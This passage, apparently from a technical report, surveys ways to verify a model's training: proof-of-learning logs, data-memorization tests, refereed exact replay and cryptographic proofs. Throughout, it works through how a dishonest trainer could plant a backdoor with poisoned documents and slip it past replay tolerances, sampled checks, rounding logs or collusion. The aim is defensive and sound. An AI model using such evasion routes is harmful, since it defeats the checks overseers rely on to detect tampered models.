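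The verifier replays the largest steps because honest steps tend to be small. Someone who joins the records of two unrelated runs leaves one large jump in the weights. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, this jump was much larger than any honest step, so replaying the largest step in each epoch was enough to find it. Replaying 200 random steps would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

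Even a light check reveals a lot of data, because the verifier needs the training examples used in every step it replays. By Jia and colleagues' formula, replaying one step in each of the 200 epochs would show the verifier about 40% of the data set. If A's water orders are confidential, A may be unwilling to reveal that much.

The statistical test of the starting weights gives B little protection, because the planted weights of the random-features construction would pass it. B should check the first entry in the log against the joint seed instead.

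### Why the replays need a tolerance

Two runs of the same training on ordinary hardware don't give exactly the same weights, because the processors and their software libraries introduce small errors that vary from run to run. To find out how much this matters, Jia and colleagues replayed the training of the smaller classifier with the same starting weights, data order and settings. They expressed the error as a share of the distance between two models that independent parties might have trained from scratch:

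| What they replayed | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, each from the logged checkpoint | 0.1% |
| The whole run, with the library's deterministic settings | 57% |
| The whole run, with ordinary settings | 96% |

With ordinary settings, the second run ended almost as far from the first as an unrelated model would. The deterministic settings roughly halved the error, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't reduce the error for the larger classifier.

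Jia and colleagues explain this by treating the noise as a small random addition to every step. The number of paths training might take then grows exponentially with the number of steps. B therefore has to replay short segments, each starting from A's checkpoint, so that the errors don't build up.

The tolerance must be larger than the error of any honest replay and smaller than the distance between unrelated models:

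max error of honest replays < δ < distance between independently trained models.

B can estimate both limits by training a few models of its own. The right δ depends on the hardware, the architecture, the data, the settings and the number of steps between checkpoints, so a value that worked for another model may not work for this one.

B also can't save storage by comparing hashes of the checkpoints. Hashes show only whether two checkpoints are identical, so B needs the full weights to measure the distance between them. Exact replay avoids these problems by removing the noise, so B doesn't need a tolerance.

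### Stolen models and lazy workers

Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind for the logs. A company whose model was stolen could show its log in court to prove that it had trained the model. A company that hires other people's machines to train a model could use the log to check that the training was done. In both cases a cheat wants credit for work they haven't done, so Jia and colleagues count a false log as a dishonest spoof only if making it takes less computation than honest training. They argued from experiments that no such spoof was available, but they didn't prove it.

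Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *“Adversarial Examples” for Proof-of-Learning*, refuted the assumption that making a passing log from only the final weights and the data takes at least as much computation as training. In one version of their attack on the smaller classifier, however, the false log passed and saved time only if it had between about 1,000 and 4,000 steps. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, refuted the assumption that a fixed tolerance is tight enough to exclude false progress. Their attack takes about as much computation as running the network once per logged segment, while honest training takes about 3*k* runs for a segment of *k* steps. With 100 steps in each segment, the attack needs about one three-hundredth of the computation of honest training.

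Fang's team, which included several of the scheme's original designers, accepts Zhang and colleagues' conclusion but not all of their evidence. The team couldn't get one of the attacks to work and found that another succeeded only when the checkpoints were far apart, a setting the verifier should control. But the team judges the scheme more harshly than Zhang and colleagues do, concluding that nobody can currently prove any check of this kind secure, because that would require a better theory of how deep networks train.

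### How a tolerance leaves room

A single tolerance for all segments must be large enough for the noisiest honest one, which makes it too large for the others. Zhang and colleagues observed that honest replays usually differ more early in training than late, when the weights are settling. They suggest a larger tolerance for early segments and a smaller one for later segments, but expect that a forger could adapt.

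Fang and colleagues proved that an ideal tolerance exists in a limited sense. There is a smallest tolerance at which B accepts, say, 99% of honest replays, and a largest tolerance at which B accepts no more than 1% of a particular kind of false segment. If the smallest exceeds the largest, no tolerance can meet both goals. Nobody knows how to calculate these values for a real training run, because the noise depends on the trainer's hardware and software.

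A fixed tolerance also doesn't scale with how far the weights were supposed to move. If δ is 1 and a segment moves the weights by 10 units, B's replay has to end within 1 unit of the same place, so the two movements can differ in direction by at most about 6 degrees. But if the segment moves the weights by only half a unit, B's replay could move them half a unit in the opposite direction and still pass.

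Fang and colleagues therefore propose a tolerance proportional to the length of the movement, which also limits the difference in direction. In their tests, this stopped every attack on the scheme that was known at the time. They don't claim that it is the best possible rule or that nobody will find a way around it.

Small errors can also accumulate undetected, because B starts each replay from A's own checkpoint and measures only the error within that segment. Suppose δ is 1% of the distance between two unrelated models. If A shifted the weights by δ in the same direction in each of 1,000 segments, the shifts could add up to ten times that distance. Later training might undo some of them, but the test doesn't guarantee this.

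Even one shift might be enough if A makes it just before handing over P. B could respond by using its own result from the last segment as the final policy. This would remove any change that A made in that segment, but the tolerance would then give B the same freedom to alter the final weights, and A would have to trust B.

### How selective checking leaves room

A trainer who knows that the verifier replays the segments with the largest movements can influence which segments it replays. Jia and colleagues recognized this weakness and suggested replaying more segments, adding some at random, or occasionally testing the checkpoints' performance.

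Fang and colleagues call a subset of the segments representative if it includes at least one false segment whenever the log contains any. Checking a representative subset is then as good as checking the complete log. The complete log is itself representative, but nobody knows how to find a smaller subset that is. Fang and colleagues argue that how far the weights move in each segment can't be enough to choose one, because whether B can learn anything about one segment by checking another depends on how the two are related.

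The rule is even less useful against an escape clause. It checks for the large jumps that a forger leaves by skipping training, but A doesn't need to skip any training to add an escape clause.

### An escape clause at full price

In the proof-of-learning scheme of Jia and colleagues, a forger has someone else's finished model but lacks the random choices and checkpoints from the original training run. A has all of these because it is the trainer, and it is willing to carry out a complete training run if that gives P a hidden trigger.

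Suppose A puts 250 poisoned documents into the data, trains P on all of it from the first step to the last, and logs the run truthfully. Every segment will pass, apart from an occasional failure due to noise, because A trained P as the log records. The log is valid, and since the run took as much computation as honest training, it isn't a dishonest spoof by the definition of Jia and colleagues. B can see from the log which documents A used, but still has to find the poisoned ones among them.

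The log is more useful if A and B committed to a data set beforehand and B has screened it. A can't list the poisoned documents in the log, because their hashes aren't in the commitment, so it would have to train on them secretly and log only the agreed documents. The log would be false, but A would still have done all the training it describes and a little more. An argument that false logs take a lot of compute to produce doesn't help B here, because A is willing to use that much compute.

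Training on a few extra documents also may not move the weights unusually far, so B has to choose segments at random. Suppose the log has 1,000 segments and A altered one. If B replays 10, it has a 1% chance of picking the altered one. To have a 95% chance, B must replay 950, which takes almost as much compute as repeating the whole run.

B's chances improve quickly if A altered more segments:

| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance of picking one in 10 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
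|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 950 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 258 |
| 100 | 65% | 29 |

If A scattered 250 poisoned documents at random over the run, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the documents would fall into about 221 of the 1,000 segments. B would then need only about 12 replays for a 95% chance of replaying at least one of those segments. But A can decide where to put the documents, so B can't assume they are scattered.

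These figures also hold only if B detects every altered segment it replays. If the secret documents shift the weights by less than δ, B could replay all 1,000 segments without detecting the change.

B can't simply tighten the tolerance, because honest replays would then fail more often. If an honest segment failed once in every 100 replays, an honest log would have less than a 0.01% chance of passing 950 replays. To give it a 95% chance, B would have to set δ so that an honest segment fails only about once in 18,500 replays. Alternatively, B could respond to a failure by replaying the same segment several more times. If A's checkpoint lies well outside the spread of B's own results, noise is an unlikely explanation.

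A deposit can make up for a low chance of detection, but it has to be large. Suppose the escape clause is worth *V* to A, and A loses both the clause and its deposit if B catches it. To deter cheating, the deposit must be at least 99 times *V* if the chance of detection is 1%, but only a nineteenth of *V* if the chance is 95%.

A should publish hashes of all its checkpoints before B chooses the segments, because otherwise A could prepare honest versions of only the segments B will replay. B should also always replay the last segment and check that the final checkpoint in the log has the same hash as the P it receives. If A attached a signature checker after training, it would then have to appear in the last logged checkpoint, and the replay would expose it.

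The same arithmetic applies to the random replays in Liu and Sharma's scheme, at least for falsehoods that only a replay can expose.

### Asking for the original transcript

Shavit sets a stricter standard in his plan for monitoring large training runs. The trainer must keep a transcript of the run, including its data, hyperparameters and checkpoints. The verifier must establish that retraining from this transcript would produce the weights in question and that no other valid transcript could have produced them. The verifier also compares the transcript with snapshots of the weights that the chips save during training.

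Under the second requirement, a trainer cheats if it presents a false history, however much compute it used to produce it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) formalizes this idea by defining a proof-of-training-data as a protocol that, with high probability, accepts an honest trainer and rejects any trainer that names a different data set from the one it used. This must hold against any feasible computation, including one that uses more compute than the original run.

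Choi and colleagues don't have a protocol that provably meets this definition. They offer a set of practical tests, some of which make it hard to find a second data set that fits the same weights. They do this by deriving the seed from the data:

*s* = *H*( *H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *s*_rand ),

where *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the documents, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and *s*_rand is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. If A changes one letter in one document, the seed changes, and with it every starting weight and the position of nearly every document. A therefore can't train P on one data set and then claim that it used a slightly different one, because the checkpoints would fit the wrong order.

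This protects against a false history but doesn't stop a trainer from choosing its own randomness. Because *s*_rand has 32 bits, A can choose among about 4.3 billion seeds, far more than the 1,000 it could get by forcing restarts of a coin toss. Choi and colleagues include *s*_rand so that developers can run several experiments on the same data. A could also get a new seed by adding a comma to a document. A and B should therefore commit to the data first and then replace *s*_rand with the result of a joint coin toss, so that the seed still depends on the data but neither party can steer it.

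Choi and colleagues give only an informal argument that a different history can't lead to the same weights. They argue that training a large network can end at a huge number of different weight settings, so a run from a random start is very unlikely to end near a particular target. Measurements by Fang and colleagues are consistent with this. When they trained the smaller classifier repeatedly with the same data and architecture but different random choices, the finished models were about 71 units apart, while the weight vector of a single model had a length of about 55.

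The argument fails for linear models. Training brings them to nearly the same weights from any starting point, so a trainer could find altered data that produce the same weights. A network with a frozen random first layer, as in the random-features construction, is linear in its trained weights. If P is such a network, B shouldn't take the final weights as evidence of a unique training history.

### Testing for recently used data

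B also needs to know whether the checkpoints in a log come from real training on the listed documents. Replaying every segment would settle this up to the tolerance, but Choi and colleagues found a much cheaper test. A language model fits the documents on which it has just trained slightly better than similar ones that it hasn't encountered. They measure this as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out documents) − (loss on document *d*),

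using the weights *W*. If the average loss on held-out documents is 3.2 and the loss on a training document is 3.0, then *M* is 0.2. On average, *M* is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document, and then it slowly declines. The verifier looks for this rise between one checkpoint and the next. If the documents that A lists for a segment show no rise, A probably didn't use them there.

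The verifier, B, can test A's claimed data order by comparing documents from the listed segment with the median rise over the whole data set. If the order is false, each document has an even chance of being above the median. If B tests 100 documents, at least 70 would be above the median only about once in 25,000 tries under a false order.

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on how much of the listed data A could have skipped. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below the tenth percentile of held-out documents. If A skipped half of a segment, at least 5% of the segment's documents would fall below that mark. If B finds only 2% there, A can have skipped at most about 20% of the segment.

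B can run these tests without training anything. For each segment, B measures the loss on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size. Measuring a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3% of the computation used in the original run. Replaying suspicious segments takes additional computation. The complete protocol uses these tests to pick segments for replay and adds a few random ones, in case A did the same thing in every segment and left nothing unusual to find.

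### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run had 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. They then tried out several kinds of false log:

| What was false about the log | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
| It joined two unrelated runs | The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier documents |
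| Some checkpoints didn't come from training | The rise in memorization was missing, even with a 1% sample |
| It listed documents that the trainer had left out (5%, 50% or 95% of a segment) | The limit on skipped data distinguished even small omissions from honest segments |
| It left out extra documents that the trainer had used | The memorization test showed nothing, but the weights moved unusually far and a replay didn't match |

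They also examined Pythia, a family of public models whose developers released the exact data order. The memorization effect appeared in the versions with 70 million and 1 billion parameters and was clearer in the larger one. It also appeared when GPT-2 was trained on the same data twice. These models are small by current standards, and the effect seems to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

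The last row of the table matters most for the river policy. A would list the agreed documents and train on them, but secretly train on its own as well. The memorization test can't find documents that B doesn't have. B could test for a particular text it suspected, such as a page from a fake operating manual, but it would first have to guess roughly what A wrote.

The smallest secret addition that Choi and colleagues tested with a replay was GitHub code making up 5% of a segment, or about 25 million of its roughly 490 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues had about 420,000 tokens in total, less than 0.1% of such a segment. The replay therefore exposed an addition about 60 times larger than the one A might need. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests miss small additions and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

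### Other gaps

Choi and colleagues also can't detect very small changes to the weights, which might be enough to insert a backdoor. They warn that a trainer might hide a larger change by misreporting its hyperparameters, or combine several deceptions that the tests would catch separately. They leave open whether a trainer could do this without making the model worse.

Their protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the trainer can't derive a seed from data that don't exist yet. If the data arrive in large batches, the trainer can compute a new seed for each batch before training on it. A and B could handle human ratings this way, with a new commitment and coin toss for every batch. The batches must be large enough that A can't try every possible order.

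B also has to see the data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, with B receiving only hashes beforehand. A and B could find it as hard to agree on such a cluster as on who should train P.

Finally, B needs hardware that can repeat a segment of A's run. If B can't afford it, Choi and colleagues suggest that A retrain the segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. B would then choose one of the shorter segments between these checkpoints and ask A to do the same with it, until a segment was short enough for B to replay. At each stage B would still need a tolerance for differences between A's new results and the old ones.

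## Exact replay by both parties, with a referee

A tolerance leaves A room for small hidden changes. B wouldn't need one if two runs of the same training always produced identical weights. Each party could then train P on its own machines, using the agreed recipe, data and seed, and they could compare hashes of the results. If the hashes match, each party has the P that its own run produced and doesn't have to trust the other's machines. If they differ, somebody has to work out who is wrong, since each party will blame the other.

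A referee could settle the matter by repeating the training, but a referee with that much computing power could have trained P in the first place. Refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary programs, requires less computation from the referee, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts it to machine learning. If two runs start in the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step where they differ. The referee only has to find that step and check a small piece of it.

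### Finding the step

During training, both parties save checkpoints at agreed steps and hash each one. They combine the hashes pair by pair into a single value, as they did with the fingerprints of their documents, and publish that value. The resulting structure is called a Merkle tree, and the published value is its root.

If the two roots match, so do all the checkpoints. If the roots differ, each party reveals the two values just below its root. The parties follow the left-hand value if it differs and the right-hand one otherwise, and repeat this one level down. With eight checkpoints, they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree after three choices.

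*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses this search between a trainer and an auditor. A trainer who doesn't reveal a value in time fails the audit, and a judge can penalize an auditor who raises a false alarm. Arun and colleagues skip the descent through the tree because, with about 100 checkpoints, it is quicker for both parties to send the referee all their hashes at once.

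Suppose that training takes 1,000,000 steps and that A secretly adds one document to the batch at step 612,345. With 100 checkpoints per round, the search goes as follows:

| Round | Steps between checkpoints | Where the parties first disagree | Steps each party repeats for this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Between steps 610,000 and 620,000 | None |
| 2 | 100 | Between steps 612,300 and 612,400 | 10,000 |
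| 3 | 1 | At step 612,345 | 100 |

In each new round, both parties start from the last checkpoint they agree on and save checkpoints more often. Together, the rounds repeat 10,100 steps, about 1% of the run.

Saving fewer checkpoints takes less storage but means repeating more of the run. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints per round take up a few hundred gigabytes and require the parties to repeat almost 6% of the run. With 100 checkpoints, storage rises to a few terabytes, counting only the weights. Hashing every step from the start would avoid the repetition, but hashing also takes time. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of a model this size. At that speed, hashing after each of 1,000,000 steps would take 174 days, compared with 25 minutes for 100 checkpoints.

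### Finding the operation

One training step of a large model is still too much work for a referee with little computing power. But a step consists of many smaller operations, such as multiplying two matrices. In Verde, both parties repeat the disputed step and write a record for every operation. Each record lists the operation, the earlier operations that supply its inputs, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash is the root of a Merkle tree built from these records, so a party can't change its account of the step once the search has begun.

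The referee looks for the first record that differs. There are three possibilities:

- **The operation or its connections differ.** The referee compares both records with the agreed recipe.
- **An input differs.** If the input should come from the starting checkpoint or the data, the honest party can prove with a few hashes that it belongs there. If it comes from an earlier operation, the parties have already agreed on that operation's output, and the referee sees which input matches it.
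- **Only the output differs.** The referee obtains the inputs and carries out the operation.

A's extra document is an input, so the referee asks A to show that the document is at that position in the committed data, and A can't. If A had instead altered some weights at the end of the step, the output of the last operation would be wrong, and the referee would have to recompute that operation.

Even then, the referee needs only about a hundredth of the computing power required to run the model. Arun and colleagues point out that the largest operation in a typical language model splits into pieces that each fit in a few dozen megabytes of memory, so a laptop could act as the referee.

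### Who has to be honest

If at least one party runs the program honestly, the referee will accept that party's result and prove any different result wrong. Suppose B is honest. All of B's hashes then come from the correct run, so the last state on which A and B agree is correct. A's next claim differs from B's, so it must be wrong. A can lie about its hashes, but this only changes where the referee catches it.

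B can meet the condition by being honest itself, as in the coin toss. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a client could hire two competing companies to audit each other. A and B are already in this position, since each loses if the other gets an escape clause.

The referee also makes deposits more useful, because it can identify the cheater, who then forfeits the deposit. In secure multiparty computation, a failed check may not reveal who cheated. The referee could be a court or the owner of a third dam. If A and B publish the disputed record and its inputs, anyone can repeat the operation, so a bribed referee risks exposure.

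The guarantee disappears if A and B cheat together. Suppose they offer to run the third dam with P and have agreed on an escape clause that works against the dam's owner. They publish identical hashes, so the referee has no dispute to resolve. Arun and colleagues also warn of related faults. For example, if A and B rent machines in the same data centre, its operator could corrupt both runs in the same way.

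B could also wait for A's hash and copy it instead of replaying the run. B would give up its own protection, and the third owner might think two runs had confirmed the result when only one had. To prevent this, each party can commit to its hash together with its name before either reveals anything.

A second difficulty arises if only A can afford the training, because B has nothing to compare with A's hashes and can't start a dispute. B could hire another company to do the run, though A might bribe that company. Hiring several would help, because one honest company is enough to start a dispute. B could also replay a random sample of the run. Exact matching removes the tolerance that weakened proof-of-learning, but B can still miss an altered segment outside the sample.

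### Why identical programs give different weights

This assumes that two honest runs end in identical weights, which they usually don't on ordinary machines. Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every calculation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 100 and 0.4 first gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

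Srivastava and colleagues give an example in the number formats that neural networks use. When they add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and round the sum to 16 bits, one order of addition gives 23.390625 and another gives 23.375.

Training involves a huge number of such sums. A graphics processor (GPU) divides each long sum among many small units that work at the same time. GPU models differ in their number of units and the size of their fast memory, so software splits the sums differently on each model for speed. The split also depends on the number of GPUs, because each one adds up its own share before they combine the results.

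Other details also change the last digits. Some processors calculate *a*·*b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that updating the driver, the software that operates the GPU, can change a program's arithmetic even if the program is unchanged. A and B should therefore switch off automatic updates until the run is over.

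Even with the same seed, different GPU types can generate different random numbers. Srivastava and colleagues used PyTorch to generate random numbers from the same seed on five GPU types, and the results were identical only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers at a time.

### Recording how A rounded

Srivastava and colleagues remove these differences by calculating with more digits than the model needs. After each layer, both parties round from 64 bits to 32, which usually discards the digits in which their results differ.

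The exception is a value that lies almost halfway between two rounded ones. Suppose the parties round to whole numbers, and A's GPU gives 2.4999 while B's gives 2.5001. A would round to 2 and B to 3. To prevent this, A logs which way it rounded every value close to a halfway point. B sees in the log that A rounded down, so B also rounds to 2.

A marks values far from a halfway point for B to round on its own, because copying A's rounding direction could give B a different result. For example, if A's GPU gives 2.0001 and B's gives 1.9999, A rounds down and B rounds up, so both get 2. If B copied A and rounded down, it would get 1.

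Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on two models. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch on 50,000 pictures, and fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on texts by Shakespeare. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) and got identical weights with every pairing.

Training took A 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and B 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, a step that normally took 8 seconds took A 11 seconds and B 13.5. The compressed log needed about 91 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 18 MB for GPT-2, so a million GPT-2 steps would take 18 terabytes. Almost all of this storage is wasted, because B had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step.

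The log also gives A some influence over the result, which the joint seed was supposed to prevent. If A knows which GPU B uses, A can predict the values for which B will follow the log and choose the direction of each. With 20 such values in a step, A could choose among 2^20, or about a million, versions of that step alone.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that A can't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every version still follows the agreed data and settings. They found that models trained on different GPUs ended about 1.1 units apart, compared with 133 for models trained on differently ordered data. But A would choose its roundings deliberately, and Jia and colleagues found that small errors could leave a repeated run almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. As with forced restarts, A can pick a quirk that arises by chance, but it must be able to recognize one and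 have enough compute to search for it. Srivastava and colleagues leave the full effect of such manipulation to future work.

B can limit A's choice by following the log only when its own value is also close to a halfway point. Coarser rounding also helps. When Srivastava and colleagues kept 27 bits instead of 32, B needed no corrections in either test. The models were about as good, though training took longer.

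### Fixing the order of the sums

Arun and colleagues avoid the log by making every machine add in the same order. They built a library called RepOps, short for reproducible operators, to replace the usual routines. When it multiplies two matrices, each entry of the result is a sum,

*c*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ₁*b*₁ⱼ + *a*ᵢ₂*b*₂ⱼ + … + *a*ᵢₖ*b*ₖⱼ.

The entries don't affect one another, so a GPU can work on thousands of them at once. Within each entry, it adds the terms strictly from left to right.

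This leaves some of the GPU's units idle, especially when the matrices are small. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama language model took about 1.7 times as long as with standard software. On the smaller T4, it took 4.7 times as long. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 2.3 times as long on a larger version of the A100.

Arun and colleagues make three criticisms of rounding logs. The method works only if errors stay within the extra digits, which nobody guarantees. It also requires more precise arithmetic than the model itself, while developers want less precise arithmetic because it is faster. Finally, A has to store and send the log. They say the 18 MB figure is for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but Srivastava and colleagues used the version with 117 million, so the log is larger relative to the model than Arun and colleagues imply.

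Their own library had a similar limit in 2025. They present it as suitable for lower precision, but it supported only 32-bit numbers because GPUs from different makers follow a common rounding standard more reliably at that precision. Each party also had to train on a single GPU.

Most of the Verde team works at Gensyn, a company that wants to let clients train models on a network of untrusted machines. Gensyn therefore stands to gain if refereed delegation looks practical. The overheads above come from its own tests, although the tables include some results unfavorable to the library.

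A and B should also treat the library as part of the recipe. Two runs of the same faulty program will agree, so if A had written RepOps, B could not detect a trigger hidden in the library's code by comparing runs. B could write its own version of each operation from the published rules and compare its outputs with those of RepOps before training starts.

### Runs on many processors

Later work at Gensyn extended exact replay to a full training run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for about four weeks. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine with an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or only a CPU, and should get the same bits.

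To make this possible, the team also had to fix the order in which the GPUs' results are combined. The software first adds up the results of the eight GPUs in each computer, then combines the computers' totals in pairs. Someone replaying a step on one device does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and adds the results in the same order. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, and neither do the random numbers, which come from a generator like Philox. The team chose the seed, 42, itself, so A and B would have to replace it with the result of their coin toss.

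Reproducible training was 5.2 times slower than training with well-optimized ordinary software on all 48 GPUs, and 6.8 times slower on eight. It used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work, which partly made up for the slower routines. With 16-bit arithmetic throughout, it was 12.2 times slower on eight GPUs. The 8-bit model predicted text slightly worse than a 16-bit version trained on the same data. Hashing the full state after every step took another 6 seconds, about a fifth of the total time on 48 GPUs.

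A typical step kept the 48 GPUs busy for 28 seconds, so one H100 would need about 22 minutes to replay it at the same speed per GPU. The run had 80,957 steps, and Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few each until they have covered them all. For the river policy, this could help a party that can't afford to replay a whole run, but A could volunteer to check the step it had altered. To prevent this, B should wait until A has published its hashes and then assign each step by lot to several people.

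*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to get the same sum in any order. It uses 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a GPU can often add thousands of their products in a 32-bit format without rounding. If nothing is rounded, the order doesn't matter. The software calculates an upper limit on how large each sum can become. If this limit rules out rounding, the software keeps the GPU's fast result. Otherwise, it computes the sum exactly by a slower method.

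An 8-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps on AMD GPUs, and separately on NVIDIA GPUs, had the same weights and optimizer state in both runs, bit for bit. With the manufacturers' own routines, the two runs differed from the first step. Switching between one, two and four AMD GPUs during a run didn't change the result. On the AMD GPUs, the method made each step take 12% to 61% longer with larger batches of text, and up to 77% longer with smaller ones. The tests used at most four GPUs, so they don't show that the method works for a run on thousands.

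Rhyner and colleagues also point out that Verde's fixed order isn't enough for such low-precision numbers, because GPU makers round the intermediate results differently.

A and B can avoid much of this expense by buying the same type of GPU and running the same number of them with the same software and settings. Training then only has to give the same result each time on identical equipment, which developers increasingly want anyway for tracing faults. According to *DASH* (2026), which speeds up one slow part of such training, repeatable runs are becoming standard practice in industry. Yang and colleagues describe the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from China, as repeatable from end to end.

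| Method | What was trained | Where the results match | Time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | ResNet-50 and GPT-2 on one GPU | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor |
| RepOps in 2025 (Arun and colleagues) | 1-billion-parameter Llama on one GPU | GPUs that follow the same rounding standard | 1.7 times on an A100, 4.7 on a T4 |
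| RepOps in 2026 (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6-billion-parameter model on 8 to 48 GPUs | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
| Exact sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on up to four GPUs | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 1.1 to 1.6 times with larger batches |
| NVIDIA's Megatron Core, as listed by Rhyner and colleagues | Large language models | The same equipment and settings only | 1.02 times |

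These figures are for one run, and A and B must each pay for their own. Using identical equipment is cheapest, but it makes both depend on one manufacturer. The referee would also need one GPU of the same type to repeat a disputed operation. An outsider checking the run years later might be unable to get that equipment, in which case the methods that work across different machines would be worth their higher price.

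Yang and colleagues offer some help with this problem. NVIDIA's standard library for multiplying matrices is closed-source, so outsiders can't read the order in which it adds numbers. The team worked out its rules by experiment and wrote readable code whose results matched the library's exactly on three recent GPU types, except in cases affected by an error they had found in the library. They also built a tool that can prove that two compiled programs will always return the same bits.

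### What the parties have to reveal

To repeat the run, B needs the complete data, the recipe, the seed and any starting weights. Srivastava and colleagues note that a company with a secret model can use their scheme only with auditors it is willing to show the weights to.

A and B don't need to hide P's weights from each other, because both will own P. Sharing the training data is a bigger problem. If A trains P on its customers' water orders, B has to see every order. A contract can forbid B to use the orders for anything else, but B will still know what they were. The referee learns much less, usually one batch of examples or the inputs to one operation.

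Both parties also see P at every stage of training, unlike in secure multiparty computation. The rule against restarts therefore has to cover the whole run, until both parties have published their final hashes.

If A can't show its data to B, it could let an outside auditor do the second run. B would then have to rely on the auditor's honesty instead of doing the run itself. A proof of training would remove the need to trust an auditor, but it would take much more computation.

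## Cryptographic proofs of training

With a proof of training, A can train P alone on data that B never sees, and B doesn't have to repeat any of the work. A publishes commitments to the data and to the finished weights. It then sends B a short string of numbers that convinces B of one claim:

*w* = *T*(*R*, *D*, *G*(*s*)).

This is the earlier formula for training, except that a generator *G* computes the coins from the joint seed *s*. A's commitments fix the weights *w* and the data *D*, and the recipe *R* and the seed are public. The claim covers the whole run, so it is false if A skips a step, trains on an extra document or edits the weights at the end.

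### From a training step to equations

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, and the only operations they handle directly are addition and multiplication. A therefore has to express each training step in those terms. Suppose P has one layer and predicts how much water B should release. For a report *x* with the correct answer *y*, one step gives three equations:

*p* = *w*·*x*

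*e* = *p* − *y*

*w*′ = *w* − η·*e*·*x*

The first equation computes the prediction, the second the error, and the third the new weights. A deep network has similar equations for the forward and backward passes through every layer.

As in secure multiparty computation, A stores fractions as whole numbers and has to prove that it rounded each product correctly. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, which avoids the rounding differences that complicate exact replay. The recipe must prescribe this arithmetic from the start, because a run with ordinary arithmetic would end in slightly different weights.

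The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, needs a trick because it isn't a sum or a product. In the system that Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, describe, the trainer supplies two extra numbers for every value *z* that enters a ReLU: its absolute value *a*, and a bit *b* that is 1 if *z* is positive and 0 if it is negative. The proof then has to show that

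*z* = *a*·(2*b* − 1), output = *a*·*b*, and gradient passed back = *b* · gradient received.

If *z* is −3, then *a* is 3 and *b* is 0, so the output and the gradient are both 0. A must also prove that *b* is 0 or 1 and that *a* isn't negative. Without the check on *a*, A could enter *a* = −3 and *b* = 1, which satisfy the first equation but let the −3 pass through unchanged. One missing check could give A a free choice at every unit in every step, so B should study the equations as closely as the rest of the recipe.

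Exponentials and square roots require lookup tables. A public table lists each permitted input with its output, and A proves that every pair it used is in the table. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the verifier recompute these tables, because otherwise the trainer could substitute a different function by changing the table.

### Checking a long sum at one point

Checking every equation separately would take B as long as the original training. Most of these systems avoid this with the sumcheck protocol, which reduces checking a long sum to one calculation at a random point.

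Suppose the weights are (3, 5), the report is (2, 4), and A claims that *w*·*x* is 3·2 + 5·4 = 26. A and B extend each list to a straight line. The line *w*(*t*) = 3 + 2*t* gives the first weight at *t* = 0 and the second at *t* = 1, and *x*(*t*) = 2 + 2*t* does the same for the report. The check has four steps:

1. A sends the product of the two lines, *g*(*t*) = 6 + 10*t* + 4*t*².
2. B checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
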